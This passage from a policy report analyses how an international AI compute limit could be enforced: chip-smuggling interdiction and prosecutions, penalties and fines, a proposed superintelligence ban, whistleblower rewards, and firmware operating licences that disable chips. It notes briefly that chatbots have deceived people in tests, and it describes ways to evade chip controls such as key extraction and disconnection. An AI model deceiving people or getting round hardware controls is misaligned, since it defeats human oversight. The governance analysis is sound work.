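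Customs officers can hold servers in transit while they compare the paperwork with licence and sales records. In the United States, they need no warrant to search goods leaving the country. To search a warehouse inland, agents normally have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime there. If they find it, they can seize the goods. Forfeiture then transfers ownership to the government, through either a civil case against the goods or a criminal sentence against the owner.

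The hold on the chips matters most for enforcing a compute limit because it can take effect within hours. It keeps anyone from training on them while a court decides who owns them, which may take another year or more.

A hold fails if officials accept a false explanation. Prosecutors allege in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas) that one defendant discussed what story his company could tell to get detained equipment back. Holds by private companies are easier to undo. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff stopped shipments to a suspicious customer and began audits, but two senior colleagues allegedly worked to get the holds lifted.

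Governments sometimes auction the property they confiscate. A compute agreement would have to prohibit auctions of seized chips and require governments to destroy the chips or send them to a monitored data centre.

### How the law changes along the route

| Where the chips are | Who can stop them | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting country | Its customs and police | The stated destination may need no licence |
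| Transit port or airport | The government of that country | Its law may not cover goods that are only passing through |
| Ship on the high seas | The flag state, or another state with its consent | Chip smuggling is no ground for boarding without consent |
| Destination | The government there | It may want the chips itself |

The exporting country is in the strongest position because it can require a licence and check it before the goods leave. But a licence rule helps only if it covers the declared destination. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a case in which the paperwork named customers in Malaysia and Singapore. The United States did not then require a licence for either country, so a customs officer in California had no reason to stop the servers unless they doubted the paperwork. Since November 2026, most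 such shipments have needed a licence, so an officer can now ask for one, and a smuggler has to forge it or obtain it by lying.

A country has full authority over ships and aircraft in its ports and airports, but it enforces its own laws there, not American export rules. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers worth about $390 million would end up. Taiwanese prosecutors have relied on breach of trust and forgery laws in a similar case. If smugglers deceived nobody in the transit country, its prosecutors may have no crime to charge.

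Beyond a country's territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast, a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship without that state's consent only on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy, slave trading or a lack of nationality. Even a lawful boarding doesn't always give the right to seize the cargo. In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, which was flying no flag, and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. No law prohibited the buyer, Yemen, from having them, and the United States let the ship continue.

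Smugglers can usually move chips by air instead of by sea. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 170 kilograms in its packaging, so 1,000 chips in these servers weigh roughly 21 tonnes, about a fifth of what a large cargo plane can carry. Police can board a plane only when it lands, but many long routes include a fuel stop. Thai police seized 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons from a plane refuelling in Bangkok in December 2009, after an American tip. They had a clear legal basis because the UN Security Council had banned North Korea from exporting arms, but no comparable ban covers AI chips.

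Police in the destination country can search for smuggled chips if their government wants to find them. If that government ordered the chips, other states could seize them only by force.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

The *So San* episode embarrassed the United States, and in May 2003 President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) to improve cooperation on interdiction. More than 100 governments have since endorsed its principles. They agree to search suspect ships under their own flags, consider letting other states board them, and stop suspect cargoes in their ports and airspace. The PSI has no treaty, budget or secretariat, and it gives governments no new legal powers. Its main practical benefit is that officials in different countries know whom to call and have practised together.

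The United States has added firmer commitments through boarding agreements with 11 flag states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, whose registers together cover more than 40% of world shipping tonnage. Under the 2004 agreement with Liberia, American forces may board a suspect Liberian ship if Liberia has not answered their request within two hours.

The best-known interdiction of this period involved the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship flying the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. In 2003, American and British intelligence learned that it was carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. The German government asked the ship's owner to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, and the owner agreed. Inspectors there removed five containers of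 parts in October. Nobody had to board the ship at sea, so flag-state consent was never disputed.

American officials presented the seizure as a success for the PSI, but the State Department official then in charge of nonproliferation later said that it had been a separate operation. It is also uncertain how much the seizure influenced Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, because Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March. The search missed another container of centrifuge parts, which stayed on board and reached Libya in March 2004.

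Smuggled chips would be harder to intercept than the centrifuge parts seized on their way to Libya. Those parts were suspicious in themselves, but a crate of AI servers looks the same whether the buyer is a hospital or a secret laboratory. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and its boarding agreements also cover only weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. Malaysia and Singapore, which appear in several smuggling cases, have endorsed the PSI, but China has not.

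A compute agreement could fill the legal gap. Its members could declare unregistered AI chips contraband under their own laws, consent in advance to having their ships boarded within a few hours, and let their ports hold suspect chips for perhaps two weeks while officials check the serial numbers. Members still could not board ships registered in non-member states on the high seas, but most of those ships would eventually need to use a member's port.

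### What investigators have recovered so far

Existing chip-smuggling cases concern American export controls or Taiwanese criminal law. By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Most of what follows is therefore allegation, and defendants have pleaded guilty to only part of it.

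Operation Gatekeeper produced the largest announced seizure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Texan businessman and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Agents secured goods in New Jersey in May 2025. The announcement's headline describes more than $50 million in seized chips, but according to its text, that sum includes cash. When the department announced the case in December, its charges against two other men were still unproven.

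The Super Micro case is much larger. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but they have not said that all of the servers did. The defendants allegedly used false records and thousands of non-working replicas to convince auditors that the servers were still in storage. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that the company's own auditors recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. The alleged use of replicas suggests that anyone counting chips for a compute agreement should also check that they work.

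One of the three defendants, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express reported the plea the next day, and *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) confirmed it. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which must be a mistake or the date of a later document. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man remains at large.

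The judge first set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but in June he postponed it to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). EconoTimes now reports that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, which suggests a second postponement. Sun's plea does not prove the case against Liaw, which a jury may not hear until two years after the alleged shipments.

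On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California company. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). The indictment covers 2023 and 2024. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. One purchase order was for 27 H100 servers at a total of about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per chip.

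Officials stopped a larger share of the goods in Taiwan. Super Micro had sold 130 servers containing Nvidia's newer B300 chips to a local firm, and Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of them reached China. UDN's court report, *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, says that customs officers would not let the other 56 leave for Japan without an export permit, and that false information in the permit application then exposed the scheme. Prosecutors say that an Nvidia manager in Taiwan hid that the buyer's rented space could not support 130 servers. In August 2026 they charged eight people, according to UDN, or nine, according to EconoTimes. One defendant, whose employer provided the space, denies any crime and says that the company acted only as a landlord.

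Florida prosecutors charged four people in November 2025, including the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). They allege that 400 older A100 chips reached China before agents stopped two more exports, of ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200 chips.

Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, in November 2026, but the investigation of the company had led to no charges by the middle of that month. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring picked up possible diversion. In June 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary nevertheless received large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia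 says Commerce had given permission. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Singapore's police found no offence, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), but investigations continue.

| Case | From shipment to action | Share of goods known to be recovered or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Up to 7 months, from the first exports to the New Jersey action | At most about a third by value |
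| Super Micro | 10 months, from the spring 2025 shipments to arrests | None announced |
| Earthmade | About 2 years, from the last listed payments to the arrest | None announced |
| Taiwan | Up to 8 months, from the buyer's site check to the first searches | 43% (56 of 130 servers) |
| Florida | 13 months, from the first exports to charges | About a quarter, at eight chips per supercomputer |
| Megaspeed | About 2 years, from the start of the inquiry to blacklisting | None announced |

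Authorities recovered goods when they caught a shipment before it left the country. In the Super Micro and Earthmade cases, they seem to have reconstructed the servers' route mostly from records after the servers had left. Investigators may have recovered some goods without announcing it, but they usually publicise seizures.

These delays would be far too long for a compute limit. At $35,000 per chip, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s. Under the assumptions used for the example cluster, those chips could perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the ten months before the Super Micro arrests, 150 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

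### Seizures compared with total smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The bottom of that range is probably too low. If the allegations against Earthmade are true, the payments this one small company received from Malaysia in 2024 would have bought about 5,000 H100s, half the CNAS minimum.

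The announced seizures total roughly 2,000 chips over about two years, less than 1.5% of CNAS's central estimate for the number smuggled in 2024 alone. Operation Gatekeeper accounts for about 1,400 H100s of that total, if all $50 million from the operation had been chips. The 56 servers in Taiwan hold another 448 chips, and the Florida exports that agents stopped add about 130. The total excludes attempted purchases that fell through after a tip, which may have kept more chips from smugglers than all the seizures did.

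One reason for the low figure is that the agency responsible is small. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had a budget of $191 million in 2025 and between 500 and 600 staff. In the Super Micro case, servers worth more than twice that budget were allegedly diverted within about three weeks. BIS also has to police exports of aircraft parts, machine tools, chemicals and thousands of other products. In 2023, according to CNAS, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress raised its budget to about $235 million for 2026.

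More funding would let BIS carry out more inspections, but the Super Micro case suggests that the number of inspections is a poor measure of its performance. BIS officers visited the warehouse in December 2025, and prosecutors say the defendants had prepared replicas for them. A tracking system in the chips might have revealed that the real ones were elsewhere. Customs officers in Taiwan achieved more, at little expense, by asking for a permit.

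### How many chips would still arrive

Suppose that a smuggler sends ten shipments of 1,000 chips each, and that the authorities seize each shipment with probability 0.3, whatever happens to the others. The expected number of chips that arrive is

10 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.3) = 7,000

A 30% seizure rate would be far higher than any rate the announced cases suggest. The smuggler would still have enough chips to pass 10^24 FLOP in about four days, at a site small enough for satellites to miss.

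If the agreement allowed anyone to hold up to 10,000 chips without monitoring, these ten shipments would break it only if all of them got through. The probability of that is 0.7^10, or about 3%, but the smuggler can raise the chance of a violation by sending more shipments.

| Shipments of 1,000 | Expected arrivals | Chance that at least 10,000 arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,000 | 3% |
| 15 | 10,500 | 72% |
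| 18 | 12,600 | 94% |
| 20 | 14,000 | 98% |

At this seizure rate, the violator has to buy about 14,300 chips on average to receive 10,000, which adds roughly $150 million to the bill at $35,000 per chip. That might ruin a private smuggler, but a government could easily afford it. To make the violator buy ten chips for every one that arrives, the authorities would have to seize 90% of shipments.

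A stricter limit is even harder to enforce by interdiction. Under the 16-chip rule in the MIRI draft, a single shipment of 1,000 chips is more than sixty times the limit, and at least one of the ten shipments would almost certainly arrive. Interdiction can slow the growth of a large hidden cluster, but it cannot prevent small ones.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that shipments are independent. In practice, one seizure can lead investigators to the buyer, the bank accounts and the remaining orders. If the shipments leave one after another, and the first seizure stops all the later ones, the expected number of arrivals falls to

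1,000 × (0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 2,270

If each seizure were independent of the others, the authorities would have to catch 77% of shipments to do as well. Quickly tracing the rest of a network may therefore be more useful than opening more boxes at random. Agents might have only days to do this before the next shipment left, but the Super Micro arrests came ten months after the servers had allegedly gone.

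## Criminal and civil penalties within a country

Even if chips get past customs, the government of the country where they run can send police to the building, fine the company that operates it and prosecute its managers without a foreign government's consent. To do so, it needs a law that makes the training run illegal. As of early December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all lacked such a law.

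### What the law has to contain

A prosecutor needs an offence with a measurable element, such as exceeding a limit on total FLOP or operating more than a set number of chips without a licence. Police can enforce the licence requirement even if training hasn't begun.

A prosecutor also needs a defendant. The chief executive approves a large run, engineers launch it, and another company may own the chips, so each can blame the others. American courts can convict a company for what its employees do at work, but they can't imprison it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. Legislators could avoid much of the argument over who is responsible by making a named executive sign a declaration of the computing power each run will use.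 The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires executives to certify company financial reports in a similar way, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

The required state of mind is harder to settle. If prosecutors must prove that an executive knew a run was over the limit, executives may arrange not to be told. An honest miscount becomes a crime if no proof of knowledge or intent is needed. Recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, falls between the two. A reasonable law might fine the company for any run over the limit and reserve prison for people who acted recklessly or deliberately.

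Someone has to investigate suspected violations. A separate bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to its commerce committee in March, would halt the construction of new data centres. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* lists the powers the bill would give the Energy Department: issuing subpoenas and written questions, carrying out inspections, and making future permits conditional on compliance. A compute regulator would need all of these, plus staff who can tell from a cluster's logs whether it has been training a model.

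### Stopping the run before trial

A trial comes far too late to stop a training run. The Super Micro case may take two years to reach a jury, enough time for the example cluster to finish seven 100-day runs.

Governments can act sooner through an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. An American federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it by up to another 14 while the parties argue about a longer-lasting order. A government lawyer who has prepared the papers might get a restraining order the same day. Managers who ignore it risk jail for contempt of court.

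Some regulators can order work to stop without first asking a judge. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out immediately, and the owner can appeal afterward. The Supreme Court upheld similar orders against surface mines in 1981, partly because the companies could get a prompt hearing after they stopped work. A law giving compute inspectors this power would save the most time at declared sites, where inspectors may already be present.

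If managers refuse to obey, officers can seize the equipment with a warrant. Taking it away would be slow, because the example cluster's 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers, which weigh about 2,100 tonnes in their packaging. It would be quicker to seal the building, remove the network switches that connect the servers, and leave the rest in place until a court decides who owns it.

Cutting the electricity is faster still, and some of the necessary equipment already exists. Under a 2025 Texas law, new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more must have equipment that allows their supply to be cut during a power shortage. The law would cover the example cluster's 100-megawatt site. Because the law deals with shortages, a government would need separate authority to use the same equipment to stop a forbidden training run.

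A site can also keep running without the grid. If its diesel generators have fuel for a day at full load, the cluster can add 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit in the MIRI draft. A site with its own gas turbines may not be affected by the disconnection at all, so officials must be able to stop fuel deliveries too. Even a complete blackout leaves the saved copies of the model intact. The order should therefore require the operator to hand them over, and officers should arrive before the power goes off so that nobody can take the copies away.

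### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an American law that would punish AI development itself. Accounts differ on when they introduced it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September 2026. But the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published that day, called the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) gives the date as 23 September.

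Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* later reported that the bill was still in committee. It will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

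The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that only matched human performance would therefore have met the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its other abilities.

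Stan reports that a second part of the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI systems, which the bill's official summary defines as those trained using 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had written its rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

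The example cluster would cross the 10^25 threshold in three days. Officials might be able to act sooner, because the penalties also apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the pause. They could use a company's written plan for a run above the threshold, or its order to start one, as evidence of an attempt.

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide reports that this penalty applies to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside a company, who violate the law recklessly. The government could also confiscate assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. This would be the bill's most useful power during a training run. Such orders would be more effective if they set a deadline in hours and required power companies to cooperate.

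The heaviest penalty for companies is what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. This penalty is hard to reverse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not properly told the jury what state of mind the crime required, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

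Prosecutors may also hesitate to destroy a company that many others rely on. In 2012, the US Justice Department settled a money-laundering case against the bank HSBC for $1.9 billion. A congressional report later found that department leaders, concerned about the financial system, had overruled staff who wanted to prosecute. A leading AI developer could make a similar argument about the hospitals and government offices that use its models. The threat of dissolution would be more believable if the law let a court-appointed manager keep existing services running while the company's chips were moved to monitored sites.

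### Whether "superintelligence" is too vague for criminal law

American courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide that for themselves. A law that relied on the phrase "exceeds human performance across most domains" would be open to challenge because the phrase doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, which domains count, or whether a system must do better in all of them or just more than half.

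The bill's wider ban has a similar problem. Roll Call reports that it extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Researchers have observed ordinary chatbots deceiving people in tests. Read literally, the deception criterion could make almost anyone who develops a large language model a criminal, and prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge.

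A law isn't unconstitutionally vague just because it requires judgement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate its danger. The Court also said that standards such as "substantial risk" are usually acceptable when a jury applies them to what someone actually did. A finished model is a real object that experts on both sides can test in front of a jury. The recklessness requirement also helps, because it protects a developer who had no reason to expect such a result.

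The stronger objection is that evidence good enough to convict anyone would come only after the developer had the model that the law was meant to prevent. Nobody can give a model these tests before it exists, and a developer often can't predict what a larger run will produce. A regulator who applied for an injunction on the third day would have to persuade a judge that an unfinished system would exceed human performance.

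An offence defined by FLOP avoids this because both sides can calculate the total in advance. But it would apply equally to a harmless weather-forecasting model, and a developer might divide one run into several smaller ones, so the law would have to add up all the training that went into a model. Better algorithms would also make the threshold out of date. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train now will take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, well below the bill's threshold.

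Congress could let the department lower the threshold without passing a new law each time. It already lets the Attorney General temporarily ban newly invented drugs, after which selling them is a crime, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The FLOP offence is clearly the better of the two for stopping a run in progress. The superintelligence offence would still be useful against a developer who reached a dangerous result with less computing power, provided the department first published the tests and the scores that would trigger it.

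### What existing laws punish

The most severe penalties now available for AI offences are for export violations. Anyone who wilfully breaks American export controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A 2025 Senate bill (text on LegiPlex) would apply the same penalties to exporting AI technology or intellectual property to China. These laws can punish people who supply a forbidden training run, but they don't make the run itself a crime, so an operator who bought its chips legally in its own country has not broken them.

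| Law | What it punishes | Maximum penalty | Does it punish training itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Export Control Reform Act | Wilful export violations | 20 years in prison, $1 million per violation | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Failures in documentation, risk management or cooperation with regulators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| California's SB 53 | False statements, missing reports, breaking one's own published safety framework | $1 million per violation | No |
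| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar reporting and safety failures | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| US Atomic Energy Act | Knowingly taking part in developing a nuclear weapon | Life in prison, with a minimum of 25 years | Not an AI law, but it punishes development itself |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, not in force | Developing superintelligence or violating the pause | 20 years in prison, dissolution, forfeiture | Yes |

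The European and American state laws use FLOP to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. Illinois's SB 315 also regulates developers' safety practices. A company above the EU, SB 53 or RAISE Act threshold may keep training indefinitely if it files the documents and manages the risks as the law requires. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, but such an order would have little effect on a developer that keeps its model off that market.

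Sanders and Casar's press release compares their 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The main American offence is much harsher, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Twenty years matches the penalty for a related offence, helping a foreign terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear weapons programme. The lower sentence seems reasonable for AI, because the nuclear offence requires proof that the defendant knowingly took part, whereas recklessness would be enough under the bill. An AI developer may also not know what a training run will produce, while someone assembling a bomb knows what it is for.

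### What Chinese law permits

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, exempt research that stays inside a company or laboratory, and set no limit on training compute. Only the national legislature can create a crime in China, so the ministries that write most AI rules could not by themselves make it a crime to exceed such a limit.

Chinese officials have broader powers to shut a site down. Under the Work Safety Law, if a business refuses an order to stop work that threatens an accident, officials can tell the power company to disconnect it, normally after 24 hours' notice but sooner in an emergency. Other laws let agencies seal premises or hold equipment for 30 days and extend this by another 30. A training run isn't obviously an accident hazard, so China would probably want an explicit law before using these powers to enforce a compute limit, and an agreement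 could require it to pass one.

China has cut off large computing sites before. In June 2021, officials in Sichuan gave power companies about two days to disconnect 26 suspected Bitcoin mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at more than two-fifths that spring and zero in July. By January 2022 it was back to about a fifth, evidently because miners had found hidden sites or disguised their location. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, because its chips have to work closely together, while Bitcoin machines can be scattered in small groups. The episode still suggests that a government can disconnect known sites within days, but that hidden ones will keep running after the crackdown.

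### What a fine costs a large company

Take a company with $70 billion in annual revenue. The EU's 3% fine would cost it $2.1 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A fine usually arrives after the run has finished, so the violation pays if the gain G is greater than prL. With the chance of detection p at 0.9 and of an effective response r at 0.8, the expected fine is

0.9 × 0.8 × $2.1 billion = about $1.5 billion

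If a model is worth more than that to the company, it is worth the risk. The smaller penalties are negligible. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for violations, according to CongressDocket's summary. It would also make them join a federal testing programme and disclose material such as code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The table assumes each penalty applies to a forbidden 100-day run.

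| Penalty | Cost to the company | Time to earn that revenue | Gain above which violating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 7.5 minutes | $0.7 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | $2.2 million |
| Proposed $1 million a day | $100 million | 12.5 hours | $72 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% | $2.1 billion | 11 days | $1.5 billion |

Even the proposed daily fine is less than the $1.6 million in value that the example cluster's chips lose each day if they last five years. The fine is a minimum, so a regulator could ask for more, but a company could treat the minimum as another running cost.

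Suppose the new model raised the company's revenue by 10% for one year and half of the increase was profit. G would be $3.5 billion, and the fine would have to reach about $4.9 billion, or 7% of revenue, to deter the violation. The EU's AI Act already sets a maximum fine of 7% for the practices it bans outright, such as social scoring, so legislators have a precedent for a fine of this size. But if r were only 0.2, because the company expected years of appeals and a cheap settlement, the fine would have to exceed $19 billion.

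Fines set as a percentage of sales work worst against a new company with billions in investment and almost no sales. The EU's €15 million minimum would be well under 1% of the price of the example cluster's chips. Legislators could instead tie the fine to the value of the hardware used, and confiscate the hardware as well. A start-up and an established company would then lose about the same amount for the same training run.

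### Executives and informers

Shareholders pay a company's fine, so it may not deter an executive who expects the new model to make her famous. She cannot pass on a prison sentence, so personal liability puts the loss on the person who makes the decision, and it works even if the company is nearly bankrupt. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so a five-year sentence that executives expect to serve may deter them more than a 20-year sentence they don't expect to serve.

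Personal liability has weaknesses too. An executive who believes that her company must build superintelligence before a rival does may accept the risk of prison, and she may expect the government to protect her. American federal prosecutors answer to an administration that can decline to bring a case, and the president can pardon federal crimes. At the United Nations in September, President Trump opposed outside control of AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. A state-level offence would allow state prosecutors to bring cases as well, and the president could not pardon it.

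Rewards for informers are meant to raise p instead. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its largest award, in 2023, was nearly $279 million. At the same rates, an informer whose report led to the $2.1 billion fine would receive between $210 million and $630 million. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they report serious risks, but it offers no reward. Even a reward of 30% of its maximum fine would be only $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

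Many people could report a large training run. If 100 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A reward that raises each person's chance to 5% would raise the overall chance to over 99%. With only 20 insiders, the same reward would raise the overall chance from 18% to 64%. The real effect could be smaller because people who work together influence one another, and a violator can choose loyal staff. But rewards seem most valuable at small hidden sites, where detection is weakest.

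The reward for reporting a violation should not depend on collecting a fine. A tip that stops a training run in its first week is far more useful than one that arrives after the model is finished, but it may lead to a small penalty or none. A government could pay fixed rewards from a public fund, with larger amounts for earlier reports, and prosecute anyone who knowingly makes a false report.

The two methods can also work against each other. An engineer who could go to prison for her part in a run has a strong reason to keep quiet about it. Limiting prison mainly to decision-makers, as Sanders and Casar's bill appears to do, reduces the problem. American competition law gives immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. A compute law could offer the same immunity to the first person who reports a forbidden run while it can still be stopped, even an executive who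 approved it.

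## Disabling chips remotely

Even if an informer reveals a forbidden training run, only the government that controls the building can send in the police. If that government is protecting the run, other states need a way to stop the chips from outside. Chips could be built to stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission. Researchers have published designs for this, but as of early December 2026 no leading AI chip was known to include one.

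### Tracking, slowing and stopping chips

Debates about chip security often mix up four functions, and only two of them can end a training run.

Location verification can show authorities where a chip is, but it does not stop the chip from training. The most promising method measures how long the chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. The owner can delay the response but not speed it up, so it is hard to pass off a distant chip as a nearby one. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to identify itself could still fake its location.

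Limits on speed or networking make a chip less useful for large training runs. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the normal speed, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Scher and Thiergart suggest a much tighter limit, which would let chips exchange data freely within groups of, say, 128 but send little more than text outside the group. On the assumptions used for the example cluster, one such group would need more than seven months to pass 10^24 FLOP.

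Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an off command, a message that makes a chip stop at once, to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. A violator would disconnect its chips first, so Petrie prefers a form of operating licence, which is a signed, expiring permission that a chip must hold to keep running at full capability. In his design, the chip stops unless it has recently received approval.

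| Function | Effect on a forbidden run | Does it work on a disconnected chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | None until somebody acts on the report | No, though a missing answer is a warning |
| Limit on speed or networking | Slows it | Yes |
| Operating licence | Stops it when the licence runs out | Yes |
| Off command | Stops it at once | No |

### How an operating licence works

Licences depend on digital signatures. A regulator holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign files. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes the process:

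1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, along with any details the regulator demands about their location and use.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and the number of clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor) that the chip may run.
3. The chip checks that the identity number is its own, that the allowance is reasonable, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
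4. The chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute anything.

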